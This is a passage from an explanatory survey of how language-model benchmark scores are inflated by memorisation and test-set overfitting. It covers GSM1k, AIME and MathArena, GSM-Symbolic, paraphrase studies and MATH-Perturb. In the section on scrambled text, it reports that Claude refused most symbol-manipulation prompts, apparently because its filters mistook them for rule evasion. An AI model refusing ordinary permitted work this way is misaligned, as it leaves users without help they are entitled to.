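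These results and the stable rankings on ImageNet surprised many in the field, because textbooks had long warned that reusing a test set would ruin it. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) also describes them as surprising.

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, deliberately tuned models on the test set to measure the effect. They trained 30 versions of a model with randomly chosen settings, such as the learning rate. They picked the version with the best score on a validation set and the version with the best score on the test set, and compared the two on the test set. They repeated this 30 times for each of eight model designs on each of five benchmarks, training 36,000 models in total.

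Choosing on the test set always raised the average score, but in 35 of the 40 combinations of design and benchmark, the gain was smaller than the ordinary variation between repeats. The gain was 0.08 to 0.18 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.3 to 2.8 points on RTE, a much smaller test of whether one sentence follows from another. When every design had this advantage, only two pairs of adjacent designs swapped places in the rankings, each on a different benchmark. But when only one design had it, that design overtook a rival in 18 of the 40 cases. A leaderboard could therefore be quite misleading if only some of its entries were chosen on the test set.

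Fregonara and colleagues also tested their chosen CIFAR-10 models on the 2,000 images in Recht and colleagues' rebuilt test. The versions chosen using the original test set no longer had a clear advantage over those chosen using the validation set. A rebuilt test should have this effect, because gains that depend on the particular test items disappear on new ones.

These studies give only limited reassurance about language models. Fregonara and colleagues chose among 30 random settings, but a developer who studies each result before deciding what to try next may overfit more. Small tests are also easier to overfit. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively suggest using at least 10,000 test items, but GSM8K has 1,319 and some popular mathematics tests have 30. The studies also measured only the effect of choosing models by their test scores. Language models may have trained on the test items themselves,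 because they learn from web text that includes many test questions with their answers.

### GSM1k

Zhang and colleagues commissioned GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new grade-school math problems, to measure how much overfitting of either kind had raised GSM8K scores. They estimated the number of steps in each GSM8K problem by counting the calculations marked in its solution. They then asked writers for new problems with the same distribution of step counts and showed them GSM8K examples chosen to match those counts.

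The writers produced 2,108 problems. After other people had solved each one independently, 1,419 remained, and a quality audit reduced these to 1,375. The new problems tended to have slightly larger answers than GSM8K's, which could have made them harder for language models, so Zhang and colleagues discarded another 170 to make the answers similar in size to GSM8K's.

Most of these steps should have made GSM1k easier, if they affected difficulty at all. The independent solvers' answers ruled out about a third of the problems, and people make more mistakes on hard problems, so some of the discarded ones were probably sound but difficult. The timed trial described earlier also suggests that GSM1k is no harder. But only 14 people took part, so the small difference in its favour could easily be due to chance, and the trial measured speed under pressure, which isn't quite the same as difficulty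 for a language model.

The models answered both sets with the same prompt, which included five solved examples from GSM8K's training questions. The largest drops in accuracy were about 8 points. For a model that solves around 80% of the problems, scores on two tests of this size would usually differ by no more than about 3 points by chance, so an 8-point drop is too large to be chance alone.

| Models | Result on GSM1k |
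|---|---|
| Phi and Mistral | Lower scores for almost every version and size |
| Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama | The same pattern, but weaker |
| Frontier models of the time, including GPT, Claude and Gemini | Little or no drop |
| Several lesser-known models near the top of a public leaderboard | Substantially lower scores |

The contrast between model families is better evidence of memorisation than any single drop. All the models answered the same questions, so if the drops had occurred only because GSM1k was harder, other models with similar GSM8K scores should have lost about as much as Phi and Mistral did. Some Claude models scored slightly higher on GSM1k. The small gaps of the strongest models are harder to interpret, because a model that can really solve 95% of such problems can gain at most five percentage points from memorising the rest.

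The models with large drops still solved many of the new problems. Phi-2 lost 6 points but solved more than half of them, about as many as Llama2-70B, a model more than 25 times its size. Its GSM8K score was inflated but mostly reflected real ability.

Zhang and colleagues then looked for signs that the models had seen the test. A language model assigns a probability to every piece of text, and it tends to assign higher probabilities to text from its training data. For each model they calculated the average log-probability per character of the GSM8K test items,

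$$\frac{1}{c}\sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i}),$$

where $x_i$ is the $i$-th token of an item, $x_{<i}$ is the text before it, and $c$ is the item's length in characters. Models that found GSM8K more probable tended to lose more on GSM1k, with a rank correlation of 0.36 (p = 0.03).

The link between the probability a model assigns to GSM8K and its drop in score is fairly weak. The lowest and highest probabilities came from two versions of the same model, Mixtral-8x22b, and their drops were similar. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL was one of the most overfitted models, yet it assigned GSM8K a relatively low probability. Its developers had trained it with a second model that scores individual solution steps, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this passed on information about GSM8K solutions without showing it the problems. The Llemma models assigned the test a high probability, and their public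 training data contains a few GSM8K items, but their scores hardly fell.

The measure is also ambiguous. A model may assign a high probability to GSM8K because it trained on those problems or because it is good at predicting school mathematics in general. Comparing each model's probability for GSM8K with its probability for GSM1k would help to separate these explanations, since none of the models had trained on GSM1k.

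By June 2024, GSM8K was already nearly too easy to compare leading models, whose developers were reporting scores above 95%. Zhang and colleagues promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025 because they expected grade-school problems to be too easy by then to tell new models apart. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, described GSM8K as largely saturated, meaning that recent models score too close to the maximum for the test to separate them. Researchers now use GSM8K mostly as a source of variants, and in 2026 at least one base model could reproduce most of its test questions from memory.

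### New competitions as rebuilt tests

Organisers of mathematics competitions write new problems every year in the same format and try to make them original. Thousands of people take the test, which gives an independent measure of its difficulty. Researchers have used one competition in particular, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which has two papers of 15 problems a year. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can grade it.

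Huang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkBench*, compared 500 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023 with the 30 from 2024.

| Model | 1983–2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 74.2% | 50.0% |
| o1-mini | 86.4% | 56.7% |
| o3-mini | 92.2% | 76.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.0% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4o | 27.8% | 13.3% |

The paper focuses on OpenAI's o1, whose training data ended before the 2024 contest. The median human contestant solved 4.81 of 15 problems in earlier years and 5.0 in 2024, so the 2024 contest did not seem harder. The paper concludes that o1's training data probably included the older problems.

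Chance is an unlikely explanation, because a model that solves 74% of such problems would get 15 or fewer out of 30 less than 1% of the time. Difficulty is harder to rule out. The median contestant solves about five problems, probably the easiest ones, so the median barely reflects how hard the others are. Those harder problems limit the score of a model that usually solves 11 of 15, and they could have become harder without changing the median. The contestants of 2024 may also have been better prepared than those of the 1980s. All five models in the table did worse on the 2024 problems, which could be due to harder problems, training data that included the old ones, or both.

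Huang and colleagues offer a second kind of evidence. They rewrote every problem once with a new setting and three more times with typing errors or irrelevant text, keeping the answer the same. Scores fell by an average of 24.9% on the older problems but only 11.8% on those from 2024, which would make sense if the models had memorised the wording of the older ones. However, their scoring rule is

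$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{accuracy on the new setting} + \text{worst accuracy on the three altered texts}\right).$$

Taking the worst of three lowers the score even if the alterations have no effect, because it gives each answer more chances to fail. The 2024 figures are also very imprecise. o1-preview's fall from 0.500 to 0.484 amounts to half a problem, and o1-mini improved.

The 2024 contest was new to these models, but a year later, newer models could have trained on its questions. Balunovic and colleagues run MathArena, which tests models on new competitions within hours or days of the event. Their paper covers more than 50 models and 162 problems from 2025. To compare AIME 2024 with AIME 2025, they adjusted for difficulty using the whole range of human results. For example, if the top 1% of contestants scored ten points lower in 2025, a model at that level should also score about ten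 points lower. For strong models, this works much better than adjusting by the human median.

Many models did better on AIME 2024 than this comparison predicted, often by 10 to 20 points. QwQ-Preview-32B, a reasoning model, exceeded the prediction by about 40 points. The gaps were much smaller on HMMT, a less famous university-run competition whose problems are probably less common in training data.

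An excess of 10 to 20 points is three to six problems, and the 2024 problems may happen to suit language models better than people. That could raise many models' scores, but it would not explain why QwQ-Preview-32B gained so much more than the others, so its result is the strongest evidence of contamination in the comparison.

A near-perfect score on an old contest is less convincing because the model may have memorised the answers. *PHYBench* (2025), a physics benchmark, reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged above 99% on AIME 2024 over 16 runs, and raises this possibility. But GPT-5 later scored 95.0% on AIME 2025, so a very high score could also reflect a strong model.

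The best models' performance carried over well to the new contests. On HMMT 2025, GPT-5 scored 88.3%, compared with 66.8% for the top 1% of human participants. GPT-5 came out several months after that contest, so its developers could in principle have trained on the problems. But Balunovic and colleagues had already found in February 2025 that earlier reasoning models' results on older competitions generalised well to new ones.

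Even a new contest can include problems similar to ones already online. Balunovic and colleagues searched the web and found similar versions of 8 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, mostly easy ones, and of 1 of the 30 HMMT problems. Contests are also short, which makes scores less precise. MathArena runs each model four times on every problem and reports GPT-5's average over four competitions as 91.3%, plus or minus 2.4 points. This margin treats repeated attempts at the same problem as attempts at different problems, so the margin for new problems could be nearly twice as wide.

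MathArena has continued to add contest problems, including 33 from HMMT in February 2026. *USA* (2026), a study of training methods for language agents, uses these 33 as a fresh test. But Balunovic and colleagues warned in 2025 that models might saturate short-answer contests as early as 2026. Even after the best models score near the maximum, a new contest can still reveal memorisation in weaker ones, as GSM1k did.

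### Whether private tests last longer

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 language-model benchmarks and found that public and private tests were about equally saturated. Publishing a test lets its questions reach training data, but they found no evidence that keeping a test private prolonged its useful life.

Their measure of saturation compares the best score on a benchmark, $s_1$, with the fifth best, $s_5$:

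$$\exp\left[-\left(\frac{s_1 - s_5}{\text{SE}}\right)^2\right],$$

where SE is the standard error of the difference. The index is close to 1 when the top five models are too close to tell apart. It was at least 0.7, which they count as high, for 29 of the 60 benchmarks.

Only four of the benchmarks were private, so the comparison between public and private tests is weak evidence and could miss even a large benefit from keeping tests private. The index also uses a deliberately cautious standard error that treats a test of $n$ items as if it had only $\sqrt{n}$. A test the size of GSM8K counts as having 36 items. If its top model scored 96.5% and its fifth 93.5%, the index would be 0.71, although an ordinary calculation puts that gap at 3.5 standard errors. Some benchmarks that count as saturated can therefore still separate the leading models.

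Akhtar and colleagues found that a benchmark's age and size predicted saturation better than whether it was private. Older and smaller benchmarks were more saturated. The age effect was modest, with 42.9% of benchmarks under two years old saturated, compared with 54.5% of those over five. The size effect is partly built into the saturation index, because a larger test has a smaller standard error.

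Even a better estimate of saturation would not settle whether privacy is worthwhile, because the main reason to keep questions private is to prevent scores from rising through memorisation. A private test will still saturate if models learn to solve its questions, but its high scores will then reflect real ability. Balunovic and colleagues object that outsiders can't verify results on a private test, and that its owners may give some developers access and not others.

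The makers of a new benchmark could measure how much models benefit from public questions by splitting their questions at random, publishing one half and keeping the other hidden for several years. As on Kaggle, neither half would be systematically harder, so a model that did much better on the published half would probably have overfitted to it. Recht and colleagues would have preferred such a hidden half to a rebuilt test, but they knew of none for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

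## Rewriting the original questions at the same difficulty

If researchers rewrite the original questions instead of replacing them, they can compare a model's answers to both versions of each question. For a fair comparison, the two versions should be equally difficult, but small edits can change the difficulty without anyone noticing.

### How researchers rewrite a question

| Rewrite | Example from the duck problem | How it can make the question harder |
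|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Janet bakes with "a quarter of them" instead of "four" | It adds a calculation, and "them" could mean the 16 eggs or the 13 left after breakfast |
| New names | Ravi's quails instead of Janet's ducks | The new words may be rarer in such problems |
| New format | "2 dollars" instead of "$2", or typing errors | The model has to work out what the text means |
| Irrelevant text | "Three of the eggs are smaller than usual" | A reasonable reader may think it matters |
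| New numbers | 37 eggs at $2.85 each | The arithmetic is harder |

Researchers usually ask a language model to paraphrase the questions, and use an ordinary program to change names, formats and numbers. They can also rename mathematical symbols, as PutnamGAP does with university competition problems.

A rewrite can also make a question easier. Singh and colleagues give the example of a question about how much Watson, who is paid by the week, made in April. April is slightly longer than four weeks, so the expected answer depends on an unstated assumption. One rewrite makes clear that the month has four weeks, which removes the ambiguity.

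To produce many versions with new numbers, researchers turn the question into a symbolic template. A template for the duck problem could look like this:

> {name}'s {birds} lay {e} eggs a day. She eats {a}, bakes with {b} and sells the rest at {p} dollars each. How much does she make per day?

1. Set a range for each value, and any conditions the values must meet. Here, a + b must be smaller than e. A problem about sharing sweets between children would also need a number that divides evenly.
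2. Write the answer as a formula, (e − a − b) × p.
3. Check that the original values (16, 3, 4 and 2) meet the conditions and give the original answer, 18.
4. Draw new values at random. For example, 20, 5, 6 and 3 give 27. The program discards a draw of 12, 7 and 6 for the eggs, because Janet would have −1 left to sell.

### GSM-Symbolic

For *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each, making 50 parallel tests of 100 questions. They reviewed ten versions of each template by hand and rechecked any question that fewer than two models solved. Some faulty questions remained. Singh and colleagues found one about a man who sells six cod by weight, but it gives the weights of only the first, second and last fish. The template should have required exactly three fish.

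Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models, almost all with greedy decoding. Gemma2-9B's best and worst scores on the 50 rewritten versions were more than 12 points apart, although every version needed the same reasoning steps. Most models scored higher on the original 100 questions than their average across the rewritten versions. Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers.

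| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers (± standard deviation) | One added clause | Two added clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B-it | 87 | 79.1 ± 3.0 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88 | 82.1 ± 3.4 | 64.8 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 94.9 ± 1.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 92.7 ± 1.8 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Adding clauses to the questions makes them harder. In one question, a 60-minute phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, for a total of $31. One added clause lowers the rate to $0.30 after 25 minutes, which reduces the total to $24. A second clause then takes 25% off bills above $10, which reduces it to $18.

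For many models, the second clause lowered accuracy more than the first. Mirzadeh and colleagues saw this as a sign of pattern matching, because accuracy falls faster and faster while the number of reasoning steps grows steadily. But they point out that one more clause doesn't always add exactly one step. The discount, for example, requires both a comparison and a multiplication. And neither clause lowered o1-preview's accuracy.

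The irrelevant clauses caused the largest drops. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B clearly made a mistake by subtracting the five small ones and answering 185. Whether the models made a mistake is less clear in other questions. One asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. Two OpenAI models left out the donated items, and a person might too if they assumed that the condition was there for a reason. Without human results on these questions, we can't tell how much of the drop reflects weak reasoning rather than misleading wording.

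### The statistical objections

Chance alone could produce this spread of scores. If a model has a 79% chance of solving each question, its scores on 100-question tests would have a standard deviation of about 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 such scores would typically be about 18 points apart. Gemma2-9B's scores varied less than that.

Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that versions of the same problem aren't independent questions. In their view, a model that understands a problem should solve every version and one that doesn't should solve none, so the scores should barely vary. That describes an ideal solver, but real models often solve even an unchanged question only some of the time, and greedy decoding hides this. The spread therefore doesn't show that the new names and numbers caused the failures.

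The average drop from the original questions is a separate claim. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested it by treating each model's score on the original questions as exact, which puts Gemma2-9B's 8-point drop at about 19 standard errors. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov objected in 2025 that the original score is itself an estimate. It comes from only 100 questions, so Gemma2-9B's score has a standard error of about 3.4 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not significant under those assumptions, which they don't share.

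A simple compromise is to treat the original questions as one more version drawn from the templates. Nine of the 25 models then did better on the originals by at least two standard deviations, compared with fewer than one expected by chance. The count is rough because the published table repeats some figures for different versions of the same model. All nine are Gemma, Phi or Mistral models, and these families also did worse on GSM1k.

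Memorisation in some older models would explain this pattern, but the new numbers may also be slightly harder to calculate with. GSM-Symbolic has more three-digit answers than GSM8K. Gemma2-9B got 98.9% of its individual calculations right on GSM8K and 98.3% on GSM-Symbolic. For problems with four calculations each, that difference would account for about 2 of the 8 points.

### Newer models on the same problems

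In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) rewrote the same 100 problems at up to five levels of severity. A language model generated 5,673 candidate rewrites, and 4,473 passed automatic checks. Three of the four models tested were newer than GSM-Symbolic, though none was a leading model when the study appeared in August 2026.

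| Model | Unchanged | Paraphrase | Typing errors | New format | Irrelevant sentences | Padding | Conflicting instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 98.0 | 96.5 | 98.9 | 98.5 | 96.6 | 99.0 | 87.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.3 | 91.7 | 93.5 | 94.6 | 94.7 | 93.4 | 74.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.3 | 86.7 | 85.3 | 81.2 | 68.3 | 64.8 | 69.2 |
| Phi-4-mini | 72.3 | 68.5 | 47.2 | 73.2 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 56.1 |

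The scores in every column except "unchanged" are percentages of correct answers, weighted so that an answer counts for more if the edit changed more of the text. The two strongest models lost almost no accuracy from paraphrases, typing errors, formatting, irrelevant sentences or padding (extra material that is on topic but not needed for the solution). All four models lost accuracy when the prompt also contained instructions that conflicted with the task, such as a hint to use the wrong operation.

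Golsefid also reports that o4-mini's overall accuracy fell from 98% to 65% at the highest severity. That average includes questions with an impossible premise, where the right response is to point out the problem. Three of the four models did so only 7% to 8% of the time. Failing to do so is a weakness, but it isn't evidence that o4-mini's correct answers depended on the original wording.

The study also defines a "collapse point" as the first level at which a model's accuracy falls below 80% of its accuracy on the unchanged questions. A model that starts at 98% can therefore lose 19 points without collapsing, so the percentages in the table are more informative.

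Golsefid kept the numbers in the problems the same, but Singh and colleagues tested newer models on a sample of GSM-Symbolic, which changes them. Across 14 model settings, accuracy was 2.4 points lower on average than on the original questions. At medium reasoning effort, accuracy fell 1.3 points for GPT-5 and 5.2 for GPT-5.1. Faulty questions like the one about the cod probably account for part of the drop.

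### Paraphrases of other benchmarks

For *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks. They tested 34 models, always taking each model's most likely answer. On average, a model chose the same option for the original and all five paraphrases on 70% to 85% of questions, depending on the benchmark.

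Accuracy usually fell as well. On MMLU, 28 models did worse with paraphrases, five did about the same and one did better. Even a small drop is detectable on a benchmark this large, so these counts don't show how much accuracy fell. The models averaged about 59% on the original wording and 54% on the first paraphrase, although the two averages may not cover exactly the same questions.

Some of this drop may come from the paraphrases themselves. Lunardi and colleagues prompted GPT-4o mini to avoid negations and to complete sentence fragments "in a natural way". Completing fragments is risky for HellaSwag, one of the six benchmarks, because its questions are unfinished passages and the tested model has to choose the right ending. If the paraphrase already supplies an ending, the correct option may no longer fit. They left manual checks for later work.

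The ranking of the models hardly changed, with a rank correlation above 0.9 on every benchmark. Lunardi and colleagues' models ranged from 24% to 87% accuracy, so most pairs were too far apart to swap places. In *Brittlebench*, a single edit changed the ranking of six open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) in 63% of cases, but these models were more closely matched and the figure counts any change in their order. For the mildest edits, the rank correlation was 0.87 to 0.91 when the prompt contained no solved examples, which is about what two swaps between neighbours would produce.

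*Brittlebench* also shows that the loss in accuracy depends on the type of edit. The table gives the loss from the worst edit of each type, in percentage points averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Word-level edits, such as typing errors | Characters added at both ends | Added context, such as a persona | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
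| GPT-5 (minimal thinking) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Paraphrasing did little harm to any of these models except GPT-5. The harm may have been small because GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, possibly in more standard language than the originals. The word-level edits were fairly severe. By default, each word has a 50% chance of a typing error, which would slow people down too. Still, a language-model judge found that only 5 of 2,400 edited questions had lost essential information.

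*Brittlebench* splits the variance in a model's results into a part due to wording and a part due to differences in difficulty between questions. If a model answers a question correctly in a share $p$ of its versions, the variance within that question is $p(1-p)$, and the average of this over all questions is the part due to wording. Wording accounted for roughly half of the variance in most open-weight models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. These figures are upper bounds because each model answered each version only once, so the wording part also includes any ordinary variation between runs.

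The models in these tests mostly answered without writing out their reasoning. When Claude Opus 4.5 reasoned step by step, its average loss from three word-level edits fell only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

### Changing the story but keeping the answer

A paraphrase keeps the facts of a problem, so a model might still recognise it. In GSM-SEM, Singh and colleagues changed the story but kept the calculation. In one of their two methods, a language model was given only the worked solution and wrote a new question to fit it. In the other, it was given the original question and changed the facts but not the numbers. A program then checked the numbers, and people reviewed every question in the final set.

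The size of the resulting drop depends heavily on the filter described earlier, which removes variants that three screening models all solve.

| Version of the 100 original problems | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | −1.2 points |
| New story, no filter | −2.3 points |
| New story, medium filter | −4.0 points |
| New story, strictest filter | −12.0 points |

The fairest comparison is between the paraphrases and the unfiltered stories, and it suggests that a new story lowers scores by only about one point more than new wording does. The 12-point drop comes from the 111 of 685 variants that passed the strictest filter.

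Even the unfiltered drop may include some added difficulty. For example, a shopper with $1,100 spends all but $11 in one variant and has 1% of her money left in another. The amounts are the same, but the second requires an extra calculation, and Singh and colleagues found that such versions were often harder for models.

They also found more direct signs of memorisation in variants that had accidentally changed the calculation. One original problem mixes grape drink with peach drink that is four-sixths water, and the answer is 14 litres of water. A faulty variant made the peach drink 60% water, which changes the answer to 13.4 litres. Singh and colleagues use this problem as an example of how models sometimes still give the original answer. Wrong answers that match the original are better evidence of recall than a general fall in accuracy, because added difficulty alone would not make a model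 especially likely to give the old answer.

### Scrambled text and refusals

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) applies 13 transformations to the AIME problems of 2024 and 2025. Some replace words with labels or insert double negatives. Others reverse the order of the words, mix two problems together letter by letter, or write the text in a grid so that it runs down one column and up the next. The prompt explains how to restore the original text for every transformation except the double negatives.

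| Model | Average drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 47% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 52%, mainly through refusals |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B | 53% |

Golikov and colleagues consider the difficulty unchanged, since a person with pen and paper could easily recover the text. But a language model reads tokens, which often contain several letters, so scattering the letters adds a hard decoding task. On the 2024 problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid and 65% when it ran up and down the columns, although the mathematics was the same. Researchers could separate decoding from mathematical reasoning by asking the models only to restore the text and checking the result.

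Claude's drop, by contrast, came from refusing most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to get around its rules.

A single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish wrong answers from refusals. Suppose two models each solve 90 of 100 original problems and 43 of the scrambled ones. One gets the other 57 wrong, while the other gets 5 wrong and refuses 52, so it solves about 90% of the problems it attempts. Both are equally unhelpful to someone who needs the scrambled problems solved, but only the first has shown that it can't solve them. Developers would also fix wrong answers and refusals in different ways.

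The 90% could still be misleading if the model attempted only the easier problems. A study should therefore report right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately, and compare the model's accuracy on the problems it attempted with its accuracy on the originals of those problems. It should also count answers that hit the length limit separately. Golikov and colleagues treat them as failures, but a model that spends much of its 32,000-token limit on decoding may have too few tokens left for the mathematics.

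### Whether stability follows accuracy

Accuracy and consistency are closely correlated, as described earlier, and Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude from this that models become stable on a task once they master it.

Ceiling effects could produce part of this correlation. Two different answers to the same question can't both be right, so every inconsistent item includes at least one wrong answer. If a model's average accuracy over 24 versions is $a$, then

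$$\text{share of inconsistent items} \le 24(1-a).$$

At 97% accuracy, this limit is 72%, so the model must be consistent on at least 28% of items. On film reviews, the models were far more consistent than this minimum, so their errors must have been concentrated on a small set of difficult items. This supports the idea that models answer easy items reliably, but without a re-run baseline, it doesn't show how much the prompt changes mattered.

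The ceiling matters more for looser measures of consistency. If a study compares only two versions of each item, and a model's accuracy is $a$ on both, the share of items it gets right on both versions is at least $2a - 1$. That minimum is 94% at 97% accuracy and zero at 50% accuracy. A correlation between accuracy and this kind of consistency would therefore be partly automatic.

Models can be consistent without being accurate. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also cite results on FinQA, a test of questions about financial reports, where Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest accuracy of 14 models (4%) and the highest robustness score (0.63). This is because the score measures how little a model's results vary, and a model that is nearly always wrong has little room to vary. Lunardi and colleagues found that among models with more than 15 billion parameters, the more accurate ones were more consistent (a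 correlation of 0.79), but among smaller models the relationship was reversed (−0.51). Six of their models had almost identical scores of 22% to 27% on each benchmark. A model that always chose the same option number would get similar scores and be perfectly consistent.

A model's accuracy on the original problems also doesn't reliably predict how well it handles altered ones. In Golsefid's study, GPT-4o mini was 17 points more accurate than Phi-4-mini on the unchanged problems but slightly less accurate on versions with irrelevant sentences. The open-weight models in Golikov and colleagues' study did well on ordinary AIME problems but lost about half their accuracy on average in the worst cases. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues limit their claim to light edits that preserve the meaning, and for strong models most of the evidence supports that narrower claim.

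Their experiment can't show whether the models had memorised the questions. They argue that contamination was probably low, since a contaminated model should do better on the original wording than on paraphrases. But their 24 versions combine two wordings of the prompt template with different numbers of solved examples, random noise and temperature settings. The questions themselves were never reworded, so a model could have recognised a memorised question in every version.

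## Building harder variants and allowing for the difficulty

Harder variants let researchers keep testing a model that has nearly mastered the original questions. Researchers need to estimate how much the added difficulty alone would lower the model's score, because only a drop beyond that amount can suggest overfitting.

### How much difficulty alone lowers a score

The Rasch model, which comes from educational testing, gives such an estimate. It places each solver's ability and each question's difficulty on the same scale, and assumes that only the gap between them matters:

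$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{ability}-\text{difficulty})}}.$$

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. A model with ability 2 should answer 88% of questions correctly if they have difficulty 0. If every question becomes one unit harder, its expected accuracy falls to 73%. This 15-point drop involves no overfitting, since the model's ability hasn't changed.

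The same change in difficulty affects other solvers differently:

| Ability | Accuracy at difficulty 0 | Accuracy at difficulty 1 | Drop in points | Drop as a share of the first score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98.2% | 95.3% | 2.9 | 3% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 73.1% | 15.0 | 17% |
| 0 | 50.0% | 26.9% | 23.1 | 46% |
| −2 | 11.9% | 4.7% | 7.2 | 60% |

Solvers in the middle lose the most points, and weak solvers lose the largest share of their score. Neither measure is therefore a fair way to compare models with different starting scores. A better one is the log-odds, because the Rasch formula can be rearranged as

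$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \text{ability} - \text{difficulty}.$$

On this scale, all four solvers in the table fall by exactly 1. If added difficulty is the only cause of a drop, every model should fall by about the same amount. If one model falls much further than the others, its drop has another cause as well, possibly that it had memorised the originals. On a real test, the drops would match only approximately, because the test mixes easy and hard questions and some questions are hard for one model and easy for another.

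Test builders can set difficulty when they write the questions. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) does this by counting the inference steps in computer-generated word problems, or the number of people in puzzles where each person always lies or always tells the truth. These counts are exact, but they miss other sources of difficulty. For example, 16 − 3 and 1,637 − 389 each count as one step, though the second is harder.

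The alternative is to measure difficulty from solvers' results. If the solvers are the same models whose scores are in doubt, and all of them have memorised the originals, the originals will look easier than they are. The estimated difference in difficulty will then include the effect of memorisation and hide it. Using people, or models trained before the original test existed, avoids this problem.

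### MATH-Perturb

MATH is a benchmark of problems from American school competitions. For *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had twelve PhD students rewrite 279 of its hardest problems in two ways. The simple version usually changes the numbers, and the original method still works. The hard version looks almost the same as the original problem but needs a different method.

In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three are picked at random. The probability that those three were sitting in consecutive seats is 1/12. In the hard version, the three give presentations in a specific order, and the second presenter must be sitting next to both the first and the third. The second presenter therefore has to be in the middle, which reduces the probability to 1/36.

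All 18 models did worse on the hard versions than on the originals. The table shows seven of them, all from 2024 or earlier. The last column is calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Original | Simple | Hard | Drop, original to hard | Drop in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% | 15.8 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% | 14.3 | 1.2 |
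| o1-preview | 87.8% | 87.8% | 72.4% | 15.4 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% | 27.6 | 1.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% | 25.8 | 1.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% | 26.5 | 1.6 |
| MAmmoTH2-8B | 12.9% | 17.9% | 7.5% | 5.4 | 0.6 |

The paper highlights drops of 16.5 points for o1-mini and 12.9 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking from the simple version to the hard one.

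o1-preview's scores almost match the worked example above, in which a model with no overfitting falls from 88% to 73%. GPT-4o lost nearly twice as many points as o1-preview, but in log-odds the two fell by about the same amount. Thirteen of the 18 models fell by between 0.9 and 1.5, so a similar increase in difficulty for everyone could explain most of the results. o1-mini's drop is at the upper end, but with 279 problems the standard error is about 0.3, so it may not differ from the typical model.

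This comparison can't detect memorisation that all the models share. Comparing results on MATH's training questions, which developers are free to train on, with results on its test questions can help. Huang and colleagues rewrote some of each. Averaged over the 18 models, accuracy was 4.2 points lower on the simple version than on the original for training questions, but only 0.1 points lower for test questions. One older model, MetaMath-13B, fell from 32% to 7% on training questions but rose from 5% to 8% on test questions, which is strong evidence that it had learned those particular training questions.

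On the hard versions, the average drop was 21.0 points for training questions and 18.2 for test questions. Training on the exact questions therefore seems to explain only a few points of the drop. The test questions may have leaked into training data too, so the effect could be larger.

### When a model applies the old method

The errors are better evidence of memorisation than the size of the drop. Huang and colleagues looked at problems where a model solved an easier version but failed the hard one. After reading 20 errors by hand, they estimate that memorisation caused 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. In these cases, the model ignored a changed condition or used the original technique without checking whether it still applied. With samples this small, the true rates for the two models could easily be the same.

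On the round-table problem, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly reduced the new condition to the old one and answered 1/12. In 20 further attempts, it was right half the time, and 30% of its wrong answers came from this mistake. So it could solve the hard version but sometimes used the original method instead.

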